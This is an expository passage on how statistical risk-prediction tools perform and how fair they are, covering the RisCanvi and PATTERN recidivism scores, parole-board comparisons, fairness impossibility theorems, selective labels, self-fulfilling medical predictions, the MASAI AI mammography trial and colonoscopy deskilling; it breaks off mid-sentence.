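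Prisoners can lower their PATTERN score. Between the first and last assessment, the share of men in the two lowest categories for general reoffending rose from about 42 to 52 percent, and ageing alone did not explain the changes. People whose category fell reoffended least. The later score therefore contains useful information, though these results don't prove that prison programmes caused the improvement.

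### RisCanvi and 78 equally good formulas

Progress in prison does not necessarily lower a person's score on RisCanvi, Catalonia's risk assessment tool. The tool also relies on old data, because officials must label each past case by hand and have too few staff to do so regularly. To label a case, they apply complicated legal rules to decide whether a return to prison was for a new crime. RisCanvi was trained on only about 1,000 releases.

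Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program. It excludes any later court cases that belong to the original sentence, then checks whether the person committed a crime within five years of release and entered prison because of it. For preventive custody, it uses the date of detention. Researchers at Catalonia's justice department reviewed random samples and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until it reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. This gave them 17,542 labelled releases from 2010 to 2019, with a return rate of 39 percent.

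Next they built point scales from the same 43 facts that RisCanvi uses. They coded each fact so that a higher value means more risk, and allowed no negative points. Progress on education or drug use therefore never raises a prisoner's score, and it lowers the score unless that fact carries no points. Vallon and colleagues had constrained their prostate cancer model in the same way.

Researchers tested the formulas on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019, of whom 29 percent returned within five years. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a more complex method. The figures below convert the reported error rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 people released.

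| Method | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Returned but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 46 | 37 | 244 |
| CatBoost | 255 | 331 | 35 |
| New point scales, on average | 241 | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from 78 point scales | 200 | 197 | 90 |

RisCanvi fails to flag 84 percent of the people who return to prison. Its overall accuracy is 71.5 percent, about what it would get by flagging nobody. Singh and Castillo prefer balanced accuracy, which averages the share of returners and the share of non-returners classified correctly. By that measure, RisCanvi scores 55 percent and the simple scales score 70 percent, about the same as CatBoost.

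The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. RisCanvi flags 83 people in 1,000 and the new scales flag about 546, so some of the difference in missed cases comes from where each sets its threshold. Singh and Castillo do not report AUC, which would have avoided this problem.

They then looked for scales that were almost as accurate as the best one and had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They found 78. Any of these could reasonably be used, and they give quite different weights to the same facts. A prisoner's rating could therefore depend on which scale the government happened to choose.

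Equally accurate formulas can still disagree about individual prisoners. Suppose three formulas are each wrong about a third of prisoners. If they are all wrong about the same third, they always agree. If each is wrong about a different third, any two of them disagree about two-thirds of prisoners. In general, if *r* of *K* formulas are wrong about a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs disagree about that person. Singh and Castillo use this to calculate the lowest possible agreement for a given error rate. For 78 formulas that are each wrong about 35 percent of people, roughly the error rate of the simple scales, the minimum is 54 percent.

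The actual agreement was much higher. Two scales picked at random gave the same result for a randomly chosen person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70 percent of people. Most of the others had scores close to the threshold. This eases the concern that results are arbitrary, but it also means that the scales make largely the same mistakes, so reassessing a prisoner with a second scale would correct few of them.

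Singh and Castillo propose giving each person in the disputed cases the lowest of the 78 scores. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and argue that prisoners cannot realistically challenge a formula they never see. Compared with a typical single scale, the policy cut wrongful flags from 305 to 197 in every 1,000 and raised missed cases from 49 to 90. It had higher balanced accuracy than averaging the scales or picking one at random.

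Under the proposal, Catalonia would still flag about 400 people in 1,000, nearly five times as many as RisCanvi does, so it is less lenient than its name suggests. The result also depends on the number of formulas in the collection, because adding one can lower a person's score but never raise it. A simpler way to reduce wrongful flags would be to raise the threshold of one good scale, which Singh and Castillo do not include in their comparison of policies.

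Singh and Castillo's training data may also explain part of the benefit. For people released between 2015 and 2018, they could not confirm five years out of prison until after the test year, so they included only the 1,958 who had returned. ProPublica's file had the same imbalance by mistake. A formula trained on such data might learn to treat anything more common in recent records as a sign of risk, much as the X-ray networks learned to recognise a hospital. The scales' false positive rate did rise from 26 percent in training to 43 percent in the test. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the missing data on people who had not returned help explain why choosing the lowest score works, but point out that any developer faces the same gap. Leaving out the recent cases altogether made their formulas less accurate.

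### New York's parole board against a formula

A poor risk score may still be better than the judgment of the people who use it. Laqueur and Copus tested this by comparing the decisions of New York's parole board with a formula. They fitted the formula to the records of 4,168 men whom the board released between 2012 and 2015. It used 91 facts about each man, such as age, sentence and earlier arrests, to predict any arrest and any violent felony arrest within three years. They then applied it to the men whom the board had refused to release and ranked everyone by predicted risk.

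The board was releasing about 20 percent of applicants. Laqueur and Copus estimate that if it had released the men with the lowest predicted risk, it could have more than doubled that share without raising the arrest rate, either overall or for violent felonies. Alternatively, it could have released the same number of men and roughly halved both rates. It could also have removed the racial gap in release rates. However, if the arrest rate means the share of released men whom the police arrest, doubling releases at a constant rate would still double the number of arrests.

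New York law lets the board weigh the seriousness of the original crime as well as the risk of a new one, so its choices were not necessarily mistakes. Laqueur and Copus accept this, and say their estimate measures the drawbacks of the law as well as the board's judgement. They do not recommend using their formula to decide cases.

The formula was trained only on men whom the parole board released, which is the problem of selective labels. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that a man who was refused parole would have been about as likely to be arrested as a released man with the same record. This would be wrong if the board noticed signs of danger at the hearing that do not appear in the data, such as threats or an alarming plan for life outside.

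Laqueur and Copus checked the assumption in three ways. If the board had been seeing hidden warning signs, refused men should have done worse at their next hearing than their records predicted, but they did not. The formula also predicted arrests accurately for 6,784 men who were refused parole and left when their sentences ended, although it slightly underestimated violent arrests. The third check used the larger group released after the board began releasing 31 percent of applicants in 2017. For this group, the formula predicted violent arrests accurately but slightly underestimated other arrests.

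As a further precaution, the researchers doubled the predicted risk of every refused man, and the board could still have released more than twice as many men as it did, which makes the main result hard to dismiss. But the largest of the three checks covers only men whose sentences had an end date. A man serving 15 years to life has no end date, and if the board keeps refusing him, the formula's prediction about him can never be checked against arrest records.

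## Mathematical results: conflicts and blind spots that better data may not remove

A better-built COMPAS would not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot have both equally reliable flags and the same error rates across the groups. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and applies to cancer screening as much as to parole. Other results concern outcomes that are never recorded and predictions that change the outcomes they predict. How much these results matter to a particular hospital or parole board depends on whether the assumptions behind them hold there.

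### Equal reliability, unequal errors

Suppose a tool assesses *N* people, of whom a share *p* (the base rate) will reoffend. It correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

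FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 35 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
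| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. To lower group A's rate to 19 percent with equally reliable flags, the tool would have to miss 72 percent of that group's reoffenders. To raise group B's rate to 43 percent without missing more of its reoffenders, the tool would have to flag so many people that only 39 percent of its flags were right.

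In ProPublica's data, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the difference in base rates accounts for most but not all of the gap.

Chouldechova also worked out what happens when a flag brings a longer sentence. If flagged people get six years and everyone else gets two, the gap in average sentence between the groups' non-reoffenders is four years times the difference in false positive rates. In the example, where those rates are 43 and 19 percent, people in group A who would never have reoffended serve about a year longer on average than their counterparts in group B. The conflict does much more harm in parole than in a hospital, where a flag usually brings extra care and the same rates may mean only that more healthy people in group A get an unnecessary visit from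 a nurse.

### The theorem and its two exceptions

The conflict also affects scores with no cutoff between flagged and unflagged people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three conditions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*: the score should be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. They proved that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

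Call the average score of people without the outcome *x* and that of people with it *y*. Two of the conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. For a group with a base rate of 50 percent, this becomes *x* = 1 − *y*, and for one with a base rate of 30 percent, it becomes *x* = 3/7 × (1 − *y*). Both equations can hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, there is only one equation, and a tool can always satisfy it by giving everybody the base rate as their score, though such scores don't distinguish between people.

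The proof applies no matter how the scores were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it also applies to human decision-makers, so a parole board that expressed its hunches as percentages would face the same conflict.

The conflict depends on unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, and both clearly hold in parole. In medicine, most diseases are more common in some groups than in others, but some tests come close to perfect prediction. With a PPV of 95 percent and an FNR of 5 percent, the false positive rates in the example would be 5 and 2 percent. Better data can therefore greatly reduce the conflict where the outcome is predictable, as a tumour already visible on a scan may be. Nobody has come close to that accuracy in predicting what a prisoner will do over the next three years.

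The base rate in these formulas is the rate of the recorded label, such as arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing. A better label would reduce the gap, but the conflict would remain unless the gap closed completely.

### Settling for nearly equal

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that hardly anyone needs exact equality. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. With such small tolerances, they find many possible models that roughly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values, even when base rates differ moderately. Their experiments on five real datasets support this. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly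 meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but they did not explore which models become possible at a given tolerance.

Bell and colleagues also found that a limit on places can increase the number of acceptable models, because fewer people are selected. For example, suppose the tool correctly flags only 100 reoffenders in group A and 75 in group B from the first table, and wrongly flags 60 people in group A and 55 in group B.

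| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 62.5% | 57.7% | 4.8 points |
| False negative rate | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 12% | 7.9% | 4.1 points |

Every gap is within five points, but the tool misses at least three-quarters of the people it is meant to identify. If it must identify about two-thirds of them with flags of similar reliability, false positive rates differ by about 17 points, even if gaps of up to five points are allowed on the other two measures.

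The reply therefore works best where an institution selects few people, such as a hospital programme with places for the top 3 percent of patients. It works less well in federal prisons, where PATTERN puts roughly half of the men it scores in the medium and high categories.

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) strengthen the impossibility results. They consider three requirements: the same spread of scores in both groups, the same spread in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score in both groups. When base rates differ, a score that is informative but imperfect can meet at most one of these requirements.

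Most fairness tests compare an average between two groups, such as the share of each group that a tool flags. In their main theorem, Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' records differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. For example, a parole tool might flag equal shares of two groups but flag many more young people in one of them.

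Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, which seems far too broad. A hospital whose male patients are older than its female patients would fail some test no matter which model it used. Smola and Smola also show that the largest undetected difference shrinks as developers add well-chosen tests, so a longer checklist still helps, though it can't certify that a tool is fair.

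### Whether equal error rates are worth having

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the impossibility theorems mostly show that several poor definitions of fairness conflict with one another. In their view, a court willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should detain everyone whose risk is above 25 percent, whatever group they belong to. The false positive rate averages over everybody who would not reoffend, including people whose risk is far from 25 percent. A group with more people at 30 or 40 percent will have a higher false positive rate even though the court applies the same standard to everyone. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the average includes people away from the margin, which here is the 25 percent threshold.

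In Broward County, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for violence. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates would be to move the 25 percent threshold to 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. A white defendant with a 20 percent risk would then go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk would go home. They argue that this could hurt both groups, because white defendants would face too strict a threshold and the extra crimes would fall mainly on Black communities, since most victims of violence know their attacker. (Their 2018 text assigns the 31 and 17 percent thresholds to the wrong groups, which contradicts this argument.)

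They also show that a false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. They gradually removed information about Black defendants, which made the scores worse at distinguishing high from low risk, until the false positive rates were equal. By then the AUC had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57. Heavier policing can also lower the rate. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 defendants in a group who would not commit a violent crime, a false positive rate of 25 percent. If police then arrest another 400 people from that group for minor drug offences, and the court releases them all as low-risk, the rate halves to 12.5 percent and the tool looks fairer, although the group is worse off.

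Calibrated scores can be used to discriminate too. A bank could score loan applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank could use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Leaving out group membership can also be unfair. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that treated women and men with the same score alike would be too harsh on women.

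The argument for a single threshold assumes that the score is close to the true risk and that mistakes do about the same harm whoever is being assessed. Neither premise is safe to assume in parole decisions. If arrests overstate one group's risk, a single threshold on the score amounts to two different thresholds on actual behaviour. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and point to arrests for violence as a less biased label. In medicine, the first premise is reasonable when a laboratory test can confirm the outcome, but it was badly wrong for the cost-based score used to pick patients for extra care. The second premise is often false too, for example when a false alarm leads to a biopsy that is riskier for a frail patient than for a healthy one.

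### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to show that most of these criteria are not requirements of fairness. In Hedden's example, everyone in two rooms receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm reads the label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50 percent. No algorithm could predict better, and this one does not use information about which room a person is in. The example assumes for simplicity that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

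| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Although the base rates are equal, which rules out the usual conflict, the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collected from the literature. It satisfies only calibration within groups. Room B has more coins close to 50 percent, so the algorithm makes more mistakes there. Hedden concludes that if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.

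*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply in which Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden had already conceded that the two rooms are unrealistic, because the people in them have no history of oppression and the room has no influence on the coin. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can be used to make an unfair decision.

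The example seems to show that unequal error rates alone don't prove a tool unfair. But it relies on the coin's label being obviously the right thing to consider and unrelated to the room. A parole score uses earlier arrests, which partly reflect where the police were looking, and a hospital's score may use earlier tests, which partly reflect whom doctors took seriously. An auditor who finds unequal error rates in either setting still has good reason to look for the cause.

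### What a parole board never finds out

All of these results assume that someone knows who reoffended, but a parole board never learns what a man it refused to release would have done outside. If 1,000 men apply for parole and the board releases 200, of whom the police rearrest 40, the board still doesn't know how many of the other 800 would have been rearrested.

| Record | Applied | Released | Rearrested | Refused |
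|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few earlier arrests | 400 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 250 |
| Many earlier arrests | 600 | 50 | 25 (50%) | 550 |

A researcher wants to know how many of the 1,000 would have been rearrested if the board had released them all. Without making any assumptions, the researcher can conclude only that the number is between 40 and 840, or 4 to 84 percent. More data of the same kind would not narrow the percentage range, because a million applications with the same release pattern would leave the same share of outcomes missing.

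If refused men would have behaved like released men with the same kind of record, the answer is 10 percent of 400 plus 50 percent of 600, or 340 men. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the conditions for exact answers when researchers compare algorithms with human decisions. Outcomes must be missing at random among men with the same kind of record, and men with every kind of record must have some chance of release, a condition called overlap. If the decision-maker sees more than the records show, researchers can generally calculate only a range.

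The first condition is doubtful for any board that learns things at hearings that are not in the records. Suppose the men it refused were 50% more likely to be rearrested than released men with the same record. The total would then be 490, not 340. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden differences makes both the tool's predictions and its evaluation misleading. Researchers can instead state the largest difference they will allow for and report the resulting range. Laqueur and Copus did something similar when they doubled the predicted risk of every man New York's board had refused.

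Overlap fails when a parole board never releases a certain kind of prisoner. A formula may still score these prisoners, but only by extrapolating from people unlike them.

### Ways around the missing outcomes

If cases reach judges more or less at random, researchers can use differences in judges' leniency to test a risk formula. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work on bail that used a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them reoffend, while a strict judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 14 reoffend. Because all these people were released, researchers know whether each one reoffended. They take the lenient judge's 90 and use the formula to remove the 10 with the highest risk scores. If 8 of those 10 reoffended, the formula would have released as many people as the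 strict judge, with 10 reoffenders instead of 14.

The method can test only rules that are stricter than the lenient judge, and it provides no information about defendants whom every judge detains. It also requires cases to be assigned to judges at random, which is plausible in a busy bail court, but a parole board that sits as a single panel allows no comparison between judges. Liu and colleagues point out that defendants may also stay in jail because they can't pay bail, so which outcomes are missing depends on money as well as on the judge's opinion.

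*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling some gaps with the experts' own judgment. If experts consistently predict the same outcome for a certain kind of case, and so nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, their prediction is used as the label. This might have helped with the pneumonia records. Doctors consistently treated asthma patients as high-risk, and a model trained on that judgment would not have rated these patients as safe to send home. In parole, the premise is much weaker. New York's board may refuse a man because his crime was terrible, even if it thinks he is unlikely to commit another. Using consistent refusals as evidence of danger would mislabel such judgments about punishment as predictions of crime.

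### Patients nobody tested

Hospitals have a similar problem when doctors test only some patients, but it is harder to see. A parole researcher knows which men the board refused, whereas an untested patient's record contains no diagnosis, just like a healthy patient's. Suppose 500 men and 500 women arrive with chest pain, and 50 in each group have a blood clot in the lungs.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
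| Patients with a clot | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Patients tested | 200 | 100 |
| Clots found | 40 | 20 |
| Rate in the records | 8% | 4% |
| Clots among untested patients | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |

A developer who treats "no diagnosis" as "no clot" will train a model that assigns women half the risk it assigns men. As with Rastall's missed strokes, neither tests nor fairness audits that use the hospital's own records will reveal the mistake.

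Restricting the data to tested patients doesn't solve this. In both sexes, 20 percent of tests found a clot, so the test results don't reveal that doctors missed 30 women and only 10 men. To extend the 20 percent to everyone, a researcher would have to assume that doctors choose at random whom to test among patients with similar records. But doctors are trained to choose by looking at the patient, and they notice things that nobody writes down.

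Hospitals can fill this gap more easily than parole boards can. They could give a random sample of untested patients an extra blood test or a follow-up call, which would provide the data for the last row of the table at modest cost. A parole board could not release a random sample of the men it considers dangerous to collect the same kind of data.

### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

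A prediction can also help to cause the outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that wants fewer dying cancer patients to suffer the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

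To see how this affects the model's accuracy, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not affect survival in the slow-growing group, but it raises the number who survive six months in the fast-growing group from 20 to 40.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
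| Everyone (before the model) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only (with the model) | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

The model's AUC goes up even though twenty more patients die within six months. The hospital has made the group with poor prospects do even worse, so the model ranks patients more accurately. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would mistake this for an improvement in care.

The same example can be reversed. If the hospital had treated nobody before, and used the model to give radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, survivors would rise from 80 to 100 and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC dropped would withdraw this one even though it was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect might help explain disappointing results such as those of the first Michigan sepsis audit. That seems unlikely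 to be the main explanation there, because much of the sepsis model's apparent accuracy came from scores recorded after treatment had begun.

Checking calibration gives more warning, at least at first. The model predicted a 40 percent chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 percent now survive. If the hospital retrains the model on its new patients, a common remedy for declining accuracy, the model will learn to predict 20 percent. It will then be well calibrated again, and the check will no longer reveal the harm.

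Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients whom the treatment could not help. Their proof covers a model with a single yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one. With a more complex model, some patients with the same score could gain while others lost, and the gains and losses might cancel out.

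### Where predictions fulfil themselves

The harm in the radiotherapy example depends on the hospital withholding an effective treatment from people predicted to do badly. Most hospital alarms are meant to prompt treatment instead. A high sepsis score is supposed to lead doctors to give antibiotics, which should make the predicted death less likely. But hospitals do withhold treatments that are scarce or hard on the patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scarce ventilators during a pandemic, and lung cancer scores that doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, they found that the AUC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1.

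*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another example, a model for allocating ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors do not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, and the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients in that group. Without ECMO, more of them may die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If the technology then improves enough to save such patients, nobody will notice, because none of them receive it.

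The clearest case is coma, where a poor prognosis can lead doctors to withdraw life support. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) are concerned more with how a wrong prediction affects medical knowledge than with its ethics. If the patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the prediction looks correct whether or not the patient could have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that the problem arises even when the patient would have died anyway. The prediction was right in that case, but the death no longer provides evidence for it. This is the selective-labels problem again, except that the missing outcome is replaced by one that always matches the model's prediction.

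According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a possible remedy is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Developers could also use data from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. However, those patients may have been unusual in other ways, so hidden differences remain a problem.

In parole, the premise holds for some decisions and not for others. If a board refuses parole to a man with a high risk score, then while he stays in prison the refusal makes the score impossible to check but doesn't make it come true. Supervision after release, however, can change the recorded outcome. Suppose two groups of parolees each break their conditions at a rate of 40 percent, but one group has high scores. If officers watch that group closely and detect 90 percent of its breaches, but detect only 50 percent of the other group's, the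 records will show breach rates of 36 and 20 percent. The score will seem to have identified the riskier group. If a tool counts returns to custody as reoffending, retraining it could carry this difference into its later scores.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think medical treatments rarely make the predicted outcome more likely for everyone, since regulators usually approve a treatment only after trials show that it helps on average. No comparable rule covers strict supervision or higher bail, so this problem may be more common in criminal justice.

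They conclude that hospitals should judge a model mainly by how it changes treatment and what then happens to patients, and much less by how well it predicts. They criticise US and European medicines regulators' monitoring plans for focusing on predictive performance. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is better but unreliable, because other things change over the same period. They recommend giving randomly chosen doctors or wards access to the model and comparing their patients with everyone else's. They also want developers to predict how each patient would do with and without the treatment. In the radiotherapy example, this would have shown at once who benefited. A parole service could run the same kind of trial by giving scores to randomly chosen offices. It would need to count new crimes separately from breaches of conditions, since officers who watch people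 more closely will find more breaches.

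## Trials and field studies in medicine

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign who receives care with the model, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model and not from sicker patients or better staff. Medicine now has several randomised trials of AI, but most measure what doctors find or how well they reason, which is quicker to measure than illness or death.

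### The MASAI mammography trial

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which ran at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

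| Score | Radiologists | What they saw besides the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10, in the riskiest 1 percent | Two | The same, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false |

Radiologists looked at each image before turning the marks on, and they made the final decision. They recalled only 39 percent of the women in the highest-risk group. A computer assigned the women to study groups after their X-rays, so neither the women nor the staff taking the images knew who was in which group. The radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

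Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts and with figures from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
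|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This outcome is closer to the purpose of screening than the number of cancers found, which can include cancers that grow too slowly ever to harm the woman. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to treatment she didn't need. Overdiagnosis raises the detection rate, but it can't improve the interval cancer rate in the same way, because removing a harmless cancer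 does not prevent a dangerous one from appearing a year later.

Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science for *A second set of eyes* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. The rate is still a proxy, though a much better one than the detection rate.

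### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20 percent more interval cancers, taking into account how much reading the AI might save. At the control group's rate, that would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether a health service should accept that many in return for 44 percent less reading is a value judgement, like the choice of a threshold.

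The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.2, so the AI method passed. The absolute difference reported in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* works out to 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

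Since that range includes zero, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. But the press release that ecancer published announced a 12 percent reduction, and Live Science called the trial the first proof that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. Gommers and colleagues write that the study was not powered to show superiority (quoted in Hall 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 versus 59), but the researchers report this comparison only descriptively.

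The evidence on workload and detection is much stronger. Radiologists using the AI found 29 percent more cancers with just over half the readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers. It supports using the whole procedure in place of readings by two radiologists, but is weaker evidence for countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

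### The 65 extra cancers

The sensitivity figures are based on screening having found 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the group without AI. Doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. They found 76 more at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards.

If the extra cancers were not due to chance, they might have surfaced more than two years later, in which case the AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Or they might never have surfaced, in which case those women were overdiagnosed. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them makes sensitivity with AI 273 of 355, or 76.9 percent. Slightly more than half of the improvement in sensitivity therefore depends on the extra cancers not being harmless.

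Hernström and colleagues have some reasons for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and none of the extra in situ cancers of the most common type had the lowest grade. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and slow-growing cancers are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. Later screening rounds should help to show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If the number of cancers found in the control group rises to match the AI group's, the AI was finding real cancers early.

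Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, notes that none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths. The MASAI researchers also did not record race or ethnicity, which Swedish clinics don't routinely collect, although up to 35 percent of eligible women had an immigrant background. So nobody can check whether this model misses illness more often in some groups, as several chest X-ray models did. Hall reports better results for breast density. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour, and in women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without.

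### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors' unaided detection after they had become used to AI software. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more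 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

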